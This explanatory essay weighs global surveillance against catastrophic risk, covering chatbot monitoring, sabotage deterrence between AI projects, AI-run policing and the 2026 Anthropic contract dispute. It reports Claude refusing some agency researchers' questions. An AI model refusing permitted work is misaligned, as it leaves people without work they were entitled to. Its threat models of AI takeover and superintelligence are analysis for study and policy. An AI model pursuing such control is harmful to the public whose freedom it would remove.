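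Users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. A filter that wrongly stopped an extra 0.38 per cent of them would do so 9.5 million times a day, which is more than the number of false alarms in the panopticon example. These errors are tolerable when the only result is a refusal, but they would not be if the company reported each one to the police, because nearly all the reports would concern students, novelists and working biologists. Monitoring chatbot messages also comes closer to watching thought than nuclear inspection does, since people ask chatbots about things they have no intention of doing.

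Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive the companies' monitoring is, and that it may become less reliable as AI grows more capable. Scher and Thiergart say a government would struggle to check it because the monitor has to know about every running copy of the model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and watching that data centre closely. This would not work for models whose weights are already public.

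### Objections to secrecy

The most common objection to keeping research secret is that somebody else will make the same discovery. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, devised public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, between 1970 and 1973 but didn't disclose its work until 1997. American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, so the ideas stayed secret for between four and six years. Good ideas in active fields are typically rediscovered in this way. Defenders of secrecy reply that a four-year delay can be worthwhile.

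Secrets also leak. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project passed the bomb's design to Moscow, though they did not publish it. A leak to a rival government is serious if the danger is an arms race. If the danger is the apocalyptic residual, secrecy still works as long as none of the few hundred people who know the method would use it or post it online. This defense of secrecy is weaker today than in 1945, because one anonymous post can reach people worldwide.

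A more serious objection is that defenders need the dangerous knowledge too. In the H5N1 case, scientists argued that knowing which mutations mattered would help them spot a threatening strain in birds. Limits on AI research could similarly slow work on making AI safe, although MIRI's draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations. Sharing details only with vetted defenders is the natural solution, but nobody managed to organise that in 2012, when the matter was urgent. A guardian would therefore need to set up the system, and agree who qualifies, before the next dispute.

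Monitoring research can also restrict freedom of thought and publication. Under "born secret" rules, people can break the law by repeating their own ideas, and MIRI's draft would have officials question people about what they have been working on. Defenders of such rules can answer that they punish acts, such as publishing or running a forbidden experiment, and that scientists have accepted such limits before. Nielsen now doubts that basic science should proceed freely forever. But the number of people affected depends on what officials choose to restrict, and patent secrecy shows that officials may decide this in private and rarely loosen the restrictions.

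Finally, a ban reveals what is worth looking for. Nielsen gives the example of Ted Taylor, an American bomb designer, who told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb but that he would not describe it. After reading this, a physicist worked out a design. Nielsen also thinks that early warnings about the dangers of AI inspired some of the people who founded the leading AI companies. A guardian could make its bans broad to avoid revealing specific targets, but broad bans stop more harmless research. The objection is weaker for AI algorithms, because everyone in the field already knows that more efficient training is valuable.

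### What delay is worth

Nearly all of these replies depend on delay. If ten laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance per year of publishing a dangerous result, the first publication comes after about a year and a half on average. If a norm of restraint cuts each chance to 1 per cent, the average wait rises to more than ten years.

The extra time helps if people use it to develop a defence. Suppose a published method would carry a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every year until a defence is ready, and the defence will take five years. Publishing now means a total risk of about 4.9 per cent. Keeping the method secret for three years reduces the risk to about 2 per cent, and keeping it secret for all five removes it. If no defence is possible, secrecy only postpones the danger, and more people may have the skills to use the method when it comes out.

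## Ways to prevent catastrophe without watching everyone

Premise 5 is that no other means will be enough. Bostrom finds that every alternative to surveillance fails against some threats, but a guardian could use several alternatives at once. Suppose 10 million people could make a weapon and one in a million of them would use it, which gives ten attackers. If controls on materials stopped 99 per cent of them, and defences contained nine in ten of the remaining attacks, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.01. Monitoring alone would need 99.9 per cent coverage to match that. So the premise is true only of threats that the alternatives cannot stop even when combined.

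### Controlled access

Controlled access limits who can obtain the materials, instruments or information that a weapon requires. Since the 1980s, for example, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held the smallpox virus, and inspecting them takes almost no surveillance. But in 2018 Canadian scientists reported rebuilding horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by post. Controlling access to smallpox therefore now also requires checking DNA orders.

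Bostrom's plan for a few closely monitored DNA suppliers would meet that need. Together with background checks in certain laboratories, it would mean collecting information on perhaps hundreds of thousands of customers and employees, but on no one else.

Governments can control fairly ordinary goods too. Since 2021 the European Union has barred the public from buying high concentrations of certain chemicals used in home-made explosives without a licence, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. The same approach would not work for the glass, metal and batteries in Bostrom's easy nukes, because those materials are too widespread.

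*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists by controlling AI chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into the models. These measures would not affect models whose weights are already public.

### Defence

A defence can work without anyone knowing who the attacker is, and it doesn't have to be nearly perfect. If each person with a new disease would infect six others, the outbreak shrinks when protective measures prevent more than five-sixths (about 83 per cent) of those infections. Masks that prevented 80 per cent, and cleaner indoor air that prevented half of the rest, would cut the number of people each case infects from six to 0.6. Against a disease as contagious as measles, where one case might infect 15 people, the same measures would leave 1.5 infections per case,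 and the outbreak would keep growing.

Such equipment would cost far less than the panopticon. At an assumed $30 each, reusable respirators for 8 billion people would cost $240 billion. If they lasted ten years, the cost would be $24 billion a year, about 2 per cent of the cost of Bostrom's tags at $140 per person. People would still have to wear them properly, including at home, where many infections happen.

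Vaccines take longer to deploy than physical protection such as masks and clean air. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public in December, a record eleven months later. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, now aims for 100 days. But if cases doubled every three days, a single case would become 8 billion in about 99 days, although a real outbreak would slow down as it ran out of people to infect. If masks and clean air lengthened the doubling time to ten days, there would be only about 1,000 cases on day 100. Physical protection therefore matters most at the start, and unlike a vaccine, it works against new airborne diseases.

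One promising tool is a lamp that emits ultraviolet light at a wavelength that seems to do little harm to skin and eyes. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested such lamps in a room-sized chamber and found that they reduced airborne bacteria by about 98 per cent. Few buildings have them, and the test result may not hold in crowded places such as trains.

Whether defence can keep up depends on the weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. Power grids and water systems often run old software that operators can't easily take offline to repair, so a weakness may remain for years after somebody finds a fix. Bostrom thinks there may never be an affordable protection against nuclear explosions, in which case an easy way to make nuclear weapons would leave the world permanently vulnerable.

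Differential technological development could shift this balance. Bostrom argues that it is worthwhile even if people will eventually invent every possible technology, because the order in which they invent them still matters. He would speed up protective tools, including ones that monitor disease outbreaks or detect covert weapons programmes. These are still forms of monitoring, but they don't have to track individuals.

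Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a similar approach in 2023 called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants faster progress on technologies that protect people without concentrating power, such as air filtering, vaccines and secure software. His reasons are partly political, since people who can protect themselves have less need for a strong central authority.

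In a 2025 update, Buterin suggested supplementing defence against a rival superintelligence by making AI companies and users legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the means to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would have a lock requiring new permission every week from several international bodies, which could grant it only to all chips or to none. Somebody would have to check that every large chip contained the lock, but would not need to monitor what its owner used it for.

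The unsolved problem is who pays for protection. Nielsen notes that protection is often a public good, meaning people benefit whether or not they paid for it, so markets supply too little. He thinks Bostrom and Buterin both leave the funding question unanswered. He considers an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax, as one remedy, though a government would find it much harder to price a catastrophe that hasn't happened than harm that has.

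### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't agree on limits to AI might threaten to sabotage each other's projects instead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, no state would make such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would not kill civilians.

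MAIM requires spying on laboratories and data centres but not on the public. How good the spying must be depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that rivals find a forbidden project and wreck it in time, V the value of winning the race, and L the extra loss from being sabotaged compared with stopping voluntarily. A state that weighs gains against losses will hold back only if:

p > V ÷ (V + L)

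If V is ten times L, p must be above 91 per cent. Rivals with a 95 per cent chance of finding the project and a 95 per cent chance of wrecking it once found would have a p of about 90 per cent, just short of that.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argue in effect that L is tiny, because a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having it wrecked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Escalating sabotage would push that state towards less dangerous methods, make it spend heavily on protecting itself, and reveal its intentions to everyone else. This is a reasonable answer, but it defends MAIM as a way to slow a project down, which is not enough for a guardian that must stop virtually every attempt.

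Rivals also have to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres may miss a sudden advance that comes from a better algorithm. He gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though American intelligence agencies had watched Chinese AI for years. Spying can also look like stealing secrets to win the race, which raises tensions further.

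False alarms could start a war. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of being close to superintelligence in a given year, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 90 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Only about a third of alarms would then be real, so a state that attacked on every alarm would usually be mistaken. But if it waited for better evidence, it might act too late.

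Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They would reduce the danger through talks, clear escalation steps and, in the more stable versions of MAIM, verification. The trigger they suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might last only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say it would last months or years in most projections.

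Proponents of MAIM compare it to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is less encouraging than it may have seemed in September 2025, because the attacks led to inspectors losing access to almost every site. Sabotage could similarly leave the attacker knowing less about a surviving AI project than before.

Critics disagree about whether AI projects should be easy to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that mutual threats are stable only if each side can see and damage the other's projects, and that states could deliberately make both easier. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. But *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026)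 recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to deter attacks on it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

Resilience could reduce the need for spying, because a state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less need to know exactly how close the rival is. But resilience is a poor substitute if the first superintelligence, or its owner, would have power that nobody could resist. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain such a lead, since China and the United States are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

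None of this deters the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even if they suffered severe losses themselves. Small groups also have no large data centre that a state could threaten to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose controlling access to AI to stop terrorists, rather than relying on mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

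### Citizens and insiders as watchers

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), David Brin imagines two cities with cameras everywhere. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other any citizen can look through any camera, including those in the police stations. Brin argues that since cameras will spread anyway, people should insist on the second city, where they can hold officials to account.

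The security writer Bruce Schneier replied in 2008 that this ignores differences in power. A police officer who learns a citizen's name can search government records and make an arrest, while a citizen who learns the officer's name can do very little with it.

Brin's second city has as much surveillance as the first, so it addresses the abuse of surveillance more than it offers an alternative to watching everyone. It would also be dangerous in the easy nukes case, because a public camera feed could show millions of viewers how to make the bomb. A narrower kind of mutual observation, in which private citizens watch governments, is more promising. In 2021 researchers in California used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in a Chinese desert. Citizens can find large sites this way with little loss of anyone's privacy, but they will not find a small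 laboratory.

Insiders can reveal things that satellites miss, but their record in exposing secret weapons programmes is mixed. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and details to *The Sunday Times* in 1986, about two decades after Israel probably built its first bomb. Israeli agents kidnapped him, and he spent 18 years in prison. In the 1970s Frits Veerman warned his Dutch employer that a colleague, Abdul Qadeer Khan, seemed to be spying on uranium enrichment technology. Veerman lost his job, but nobody stopped Khan, who went home to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme and later sold the technology to other states.

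Better protection for whistleblowers might bring earlier warnings and make officials take them more seriously. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The benefit depends heavily on how willing people are to report. If each member of a covert AI project with 5,000 staff had a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, a report within the year would be almost certain. At the rate of senior defections from the Soviet biological programme, the chance of any report that year would be about 1 per cent. A law like California's would do little in a country that imprisons people who speak out.

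Small groups have fewer insiders who could reveal a plot. If each member had a 1 per cent chance of doing so each year, a team of five would have a 95 per cent chance of keeping its secret for a year. Relatives and friends may still notice something. Ted Kaczynski posted bombs for 17 years before his brother recognised his style in a published manifesto and told the FBI. Catching him took no surveillance of the public, but he had already killed three people, and a guardian facing a pandemic weapon would have to act on the first clue.

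### What is left for universal monitoring

The threats that remain have no chokepoint and no adequate defence, and undeterrable people can use them. The last condition adds little, because if billions of people could make a weapon, some would almost certainly be undeterrable. The argument therefore depends mostly on how likely it is that a weapon made from ordinary things would do uncontainable harm.

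No known weapon fits that description. Nuclear weapons lack a good defence but need scarce materials, while some biological weapons may need only common equipment but can be defended against. Optimists sometimes add that if a catastrophe were easy to set off, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen finds this only weakly reassuring, because natural processes combine matter more or less at random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, while a person who understands the science can search directly for the dangerous ones.

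But Nielsen also observes that whether a dangerous recipe exists depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, a virus that could cause a pandemic in one population may be harmless in another whose immune systems already recognise it. Society can therefore sometimes make a recipe stop working after somebody discovers it. Ćirković's proposals to map technologies and shrink the apocalyptic residual would help little once a weapon was available to everyone.

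These considerations make a temporary gap between a weapon and its defence more likely than a permanent one. A weapon might spread ten years before its remedy, and universal monitoring might be the only protection until then. That would justify a system with an end date. Justifying a permanent system requires assuming that no defence will ever catch up, which Bostrom treats as possible but does not try to show.

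Monitoring must also stop threats that the alternatives cannot. It would fail to stop some of them, such as a weapon that takes minutes to make or an AI program that no camera could tell from an ordinary one. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that a global surveillance state might not reduce existential risk and could even increase it.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance this century of a weapon with no chokepoint, a 50 per cent chance that no defence would be ready in time, and a 50 per cent chance that universal monitoring would then succeed. The chance that monitoring would prevent a catastrophe that nothing else could is then 5 per cent. If each figure were 10 per cent, the result would be 0.1 per cent. These figures are guesses, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. Nielsen suspects that people's intuitions about such risks come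 largely from their training, so a security expert and an economist may begin with very different estimates.

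## Turnkey totalitarianism

Premise 6 is that near-total monitoring would do less harm than the catastrophe it averts. Its gravest possible harm is letting somebody rule the whole world permanently. Turnkey totalitarianism is surveillance machinery that officials build for a limited purpose and that a ruler could quickly switch to total control. The word "turnkey" comes from business, where a builder hands over a turnkey factory ready to run.

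### Where the phrase comes from

William Binney, a former official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, used the phrase in 2012. The journalist James Bamford had interviewed him for *Wired* magazine about a $2 billion data centre that the NSA was building in Utah, partly to store emails, phone calls and internet searches. According to a summary of the article by the American digital-rights group EFF (2012), a former NSA official held his thumb and forefinger close together and said the country was "that far from a turnkey totalitarian state". *James Bamford* (2012), a radio interview on the Scott Horton Show, names the official as Binney.

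In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had leaked thousands of secret documents, gave the *Guardian* a similar warning. He said that only policy restrained the surveillance, and that a new leader could change the policy by citing a new threat. The public would then be unable to resist, and the result would be "turn-key tyranny", *The Hindu* reported.

Julian Sanchez's thought experiment about cameras in people's homes, which Bostrom quotes, dates from the same year. Sanchez writes that officials might turn the cameras against the public out of malice, but also, without bad intentions, out of panic or misplaced confidence in their own secret judgement of the public good. All three men were warning about what such surveillance systems would allow, and none of them claimed that the United States was already a tyranny.

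### Builders, heirs and thieves

The people who build and run the system might abuse it. In Truthout's *NSA Leaker Edward Snowden in His Own Words*, a transcript of an interview, Snowden says he could have wiretapped anyone from his desk, including a federal judge, or even the president if he had the president's personal email address. American officials denied that analysts had such power. The system would also collect everyone's communications by design, as Snowden says the NSA did by default because that was the easiest way to find the few it wanted.

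A later ruler might inherit the system from honest builders. Suppose the government changes every five years and each new one has a 2 per cent chance of being willing to turn the system against the public. The chance that at least one government is willing is then about 33 per cent over a century (20 governments) and about 4 per cent over ten years. This is a strong reason to prefer a temporary system if the danger is temporary.

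Somebody might also seize the system by force or theft. Bostrom mentions that during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three briefcases that controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. The coup collapsed within days. Plotters who controlled a worldwide surveillance system might need only a few days to find and arrest everybody likely to resist.

Rules and audits can restrain the builders, but an heir can repeal the rules and a thief can ignore them.

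### How dictatorships have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether a tyranny could last indefinitely. He focuses on regimes that try to remake the people they rule, which killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Ordinary authoritarian governments demand less of their subjects and have often lasted a long time.

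Caplan argues that Nazi Germany had no serious internal opposition and ended after less than thirteen years only because Hitler started wars that he lost. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were most secure while millions of people starved. Change came under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Mikhail Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms and the Soviet Union fell apart.

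Caplan thinks new leaders softened these regimes largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out foreign influence, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then falls behind its rivals and becomes easier to conquer. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no freer country to compare theirs with and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival.

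| How a dictatorship can end | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign defeat | Nazi Germany, 1945 | A world government, which has no foreign enemies |
| Succession | China after Mao's death in 1976 | A ruler who does not die, or reliable tests of successors' loyalty |
| Revolt | Romania, December 1989 | Monitoring that finds the organisers early |
| Defection | The Philippines, 1986, when senior officers abandoned Ferdinand Marcos | Machines that do the work of soldiers, police and informers |

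Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make a totalitarian regime last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat came from secret sceptics within the party, and cameras would do little to expose them. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could screen out such people, and about medicine that kept a ruler alive indefinitely. An AI guardian would not need such medicine, because software doesn't age. Goertzel's AI Nanny would have to hand over power within 200 years, but that safeguard works only if the instruction remains intact.

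There is some evidence that surveillance technology reduces unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared records of unrest across China with government purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local authorities bought more of these systems after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then produced more new software for both commercial customers and the state. In later work on trade, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy this technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest.

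These findings don't contradict Caplan, since fewer protests in a city don't necessarily mean the regime will last longer. He is also writing about governments that already controlled people through terror. Cameras may let a government achieve similar control with much less violence. Tyranny would then take fewer resources and might be easier for its officials to tolerate.

Caplan's case rests on few examples, and he admits that the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they amount to a single observation. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than today's order does. Caplan agrees that a world government would begin democratically, but if it later became totalitarian, no free country would be left outside it. He thinks conquest is a much less likely route, because rivals would soon copy any technology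 that gave one state a decisive lead. Turchin's plan for a narrow AI that takes over the world assumes the opposite.

### Software in place of collaborators

A dictator relies on other people to carry out surveillance, arrests and shootings. Any of the Stasi's employees or informers could warn a friend, lose a file or refuse an order. A regime can fall in a day if its soldiers will not fire on a crowd.

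AI could do much of this work. Bostrom imagines a centralised AI police force that reliably suppresses all resistance, and robots that replace human workers. At present, a ruler who killed a large part of the population would usually provoke a revolt and wreck the economy, but neither risk would deter a ruler with such machines. Bostrom adds that the ruler would also have less reason to kill, because the police could keep him in power without mass killing and automation would make it cheap to support everyone.

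Automating the high-tech panopticon would make petty abuse rarer but abuse from the top harder to stop. If each of its 280,000 officers had an independent one in 1,000 chance of exposing an illegal use of the system, somebody would almost certainly expose it. If software did the officers' work and 100 engineers maintained it, the chance of exposure would fall to about 10 per cent. But fewer people would have the power that Snowden says he had at his desk, so fewer could spy on a neighbour or a former wife.

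### A supplier that refused

AI companies can refuse too, and one did in 2026. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, was negotiating a new contract with the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The department argued that the restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered these uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

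President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. On 3 March, Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that usually applies to opponents of the United States such as China. He relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In August a federal court in California ruled that Hegseth had misused one of the laws and had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). An appeals court in Washington heard the case under the other law in May. Judge Karen Henderson called the department's action "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported, but the court upheld the action on 25 September by two votes to one.

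The majority held that under this law a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. The court also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. By mid-November 2026 Anthropic had challenged the ruling, but the exclusion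 still stood.

The dispute does not show that the department planned mass surveillance, which it said the law already dealt with. Its fear that a tool might stop working mid-battle is also serious, and many people would not want a private company to decide which military operations go ahead. But a supplier's refusal is a weaker check on a government than an army's, because the government can buy elsewhere. Canadian Lawyer reports that Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's demands. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* adds that the government could now use the same law against other American companies whose restrictions get in its way.

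Anthropic told the court that it cannot control its models once the military has deployed them on classified systems. The remaining safeguard would be the model's training, which can make it refuse some requests. The appeals court treated the possibility of such refusals as part of the risk. A government that wanted an obedient surveillance system would have a legal argument for excluding models trained to refuse some requests.

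### Weighing tyranny against extinction

The writer Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, asks whether people would rather give up their freedom from an international inspector who might, in rare cases, search their freezer for anthrax, or their freedom from dying in a biological attack. Most people would let the inspector in. Caplan objects that the question assumes the best kind of world government and leaves out the chance of getting the worst kind.

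A simple comparison includes that chance. Monitoring is worth accepting only if:

extinction risk averted × badness of extinction > tyranny risk added × badness of tyranny

Suppose, with invented figures, that worldwide monitoring would cut the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points and add 3 points to the risk of permanent tyranny. Monitoring would then be worth it only if permanent tyranny is less than two-thirds as bad as extinction. Somebody who thinks the two are equally bad should refuse it. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make the case against monitoring stronger.

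The comparison so far assumes that monitoring does no harm unless it leads to tyranny. If the everyday loss of privacy and trust were 0.5 per cent as bad as extinction, it would cancel a quarter of the benefit, and monitoring would be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than half as bad as extinction.

The answer changes much more if civilisation could recover from the disaster. The table keeps the same 2 and 3 points, and the badness figures are again invented.

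| Disaster averted | Badness (extinction = 1) | Monitoring is worth it only if tyranny's badness is below |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 | 0.67 |
| Death of 15 per cent of people, counting only the deaths | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Collapse and recovery, counting all future generations | 0.01 | 0.007 |

A person who cares mainly about future generations would consider a collapse followed by recovery far less bad than extinction, because most of those generations would still live. Permanent tyranny would harm nearly all of them, so to this person, risking it to prevent a recoverable disaster is a very poor trade. This weakens the case for monitoring against easy nukes and anything else that meets Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold without threatening extinction. The trade looks much better if the tyranny would also end after a few decades, so it matters a great deal whether a global tyranny could end.

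The other inputs are just as uncertain. The earlier guesses for the chance that monitoring would stop a catastrophe that nothing else could prevent ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent. If that catastrophe were extinction and the added risk of tyranny stayed at 3 points, monitoring would be worth it at 5 per cent even if tyranny were one and a half times as bad as extinction. At 0.1 per cent, it would be worth it only if tyranny were less than a thirtieth as bad.

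Caplan, an economist, puts the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges in the next 1,000 years and lasts at least another 1,000 at 5 per cent. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He says these figures are guesses. If they are right, a guardian that merged all countries into one would add nearly 25 percentage points of risk. If tyranny is two-thirds as bad as extinction, the guardian would have to cut the risk of extinction by almost 17 points to justify that increase. A guardian that only ran inspections and left countries independent would presumably add much less risk.

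A tyrannical guardian might also be worse at its original job. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such states can be very effective against a danger their leaders take seriously. Stalin got nuclear weapons quickly by making them the priority of the whole economy.

### The case for building it early

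Bostrom accepts much of this. He writes that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, the rulers might never allow an experiment that revealed a better way to live. He also says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, but the same cameras would work just as well against acts that only the rulers oppose.

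His main reply is that a well-intentioned project begun in a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because it could forestall a worse one that a frightened government would start in a crisis. Suppose a system built in a calm period has a 5 per cent chance of leading to tyranny, and one built in a crisis has a 20 per cent chance. If the chance of such a crisis is c, waiting carries a risk of 20 per cent × c, so building early is safer only if c is above 25 per cent.

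This assumes that a system built in calm times stays safe in a crisis. But a frightened government would have a finished system to misuse, and Sanchez lists panic among the dangers. If a crisis added 10 points to the early system's risk, building early would be safer only if c were above 50 per cent. Bostrom acknowledges that the system might have flaws that appear only after a period of normal use, and that other states might copy it without its safeguards. Either would raise that threshold further.

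He also replies that even if the project increased the risk of totalitarianism on balance, the increase might be worth accepting for protection against weapons that anyone could use. Caplan agrees in principle that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity really were doomed without decisive action. But he doubts that people can recognise such a situation. Totalitarian movements have always claimed that a grave danger required great sacrifices, and he thinks few of the problems they set out to solve were as intolerable as they seemed at the time.

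## How later governments have reused surveillance systems

The probabilities of tyranny used so far are guesses, and historical evidence can't replace them with measurements. But there are many recorded cases of repurposing, which means using data or monitoring systems for purposes other than the ones they were built for. In most of these cases, an existing or new government used a set of records against a particular group and did not establish total control.

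### The Dutch population registers

In the 1930s the Netherlands built a register of its whole population for administration and statistics. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) quotes H. W. Methorst, then head of the Dutch statistical office, who wrote proudly in 1938 that the register would follow each person "from cradle to grave". Germany invaded in May 1940, and by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor as head of the population registration office, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies.

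Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, describes how the German administration registered Jews in the occupied Netherlands. In January 1941 it ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and hardly anyone refused. Of the 160,820 people who came forward, the Nazis classed 140,001 as Jewish. Officials copied the details onto each person's card in the population register and compiled a separate card catalogue of Jews, one copy of which went to the German office that selected people for deportation. Deportations to the death camps began in July 1942. Only about 27 per cent of the Jews in the Netherlands survived the occupation, compared with 60 per cent in Belgium and 75 per cent in France.

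Historians disagree about how much of this difference the registers explain. By Croes's account, the historian J. C. H. Blom gives most weight to the thoroughness of the Dutch bureaucracy, especially its almost complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards. Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German educational site, adds that the "J" stamped on a card let any policeman or SS guard recognise a Jew in the street. Seltzer and Anderson point out that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. But Croes found that hardly anyone refused to register. The historian Bob Moore instead attributes the refugees' survival to German Jews knowing what to expect from the Nazis, and to some of them holding posts in the Jewish Council and the Westerbork transit camp that let them delay the deportation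 of their compatriots.

Croes objects to easy explanations mainly because survival varied so much within the country. On the lists he used, 20 per cent of Jews survived in the province of Drenthe and 51 per cent in Utrecht. The rate was 12 per cent in the town of Winschoten and 52 per cent in Enschede, although the same registration system covered all four places. He thinks the German security police were better at hunting down hidden Jews in some districts than in others. Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, stress German police control over the deportations. The police used this control to deceive people, for example by issuing tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and later withdrawing them one by one. Networks to hide people developed only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when the Germans had already deported most Dutch Jews.

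The registers could still have raised the death rate in every town. Because they were the same everywhere, they just cannot explain why the rate differed between towns. They probably mattered most for people still living at their registered addresses, and less for the 25,000 to 30,000 who went into hiding.

The data was difficult to destroy. In March 1943 a resistance group set fire to the Amsterdam register but destroyed only about 15 per cent of the cards. After the war the Dutch government destroyed the registration forms, and in April 1946 it told municipalities to send in every card marked with a "J" for destruction. But many municipalities had kept copies of the lists they had made for the German police. These copies, which contain the names of more than 126,000 people, made Croes's study possible.

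### Biometric systems in Afghanistan

After 2001, foreign governments, United Nations agencies and the World Bank helped build identity and payroll systems in Afghanistan. The systems held iris scans, fingerprints, photographs, home addresses and the names of relatives. The Taliban gained control of the systems when it took Kabul in August 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*. The organisation thinks the Taliban may already have used the data against opponents in some cases.

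It is uncertain how much of the biometric data left in Afghanistan the Taliban can use. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* questions whether they have working access to the records, and Input's *Taliban utilizes leftover biometric data to monitor Afghans* quotes a man whom they checked without finding a match. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* cites local reports from 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters stopped buses, checked passengers with biometric scanners and killed those they identified as members of the security forces. Nobody knows where the data for those checks came from.

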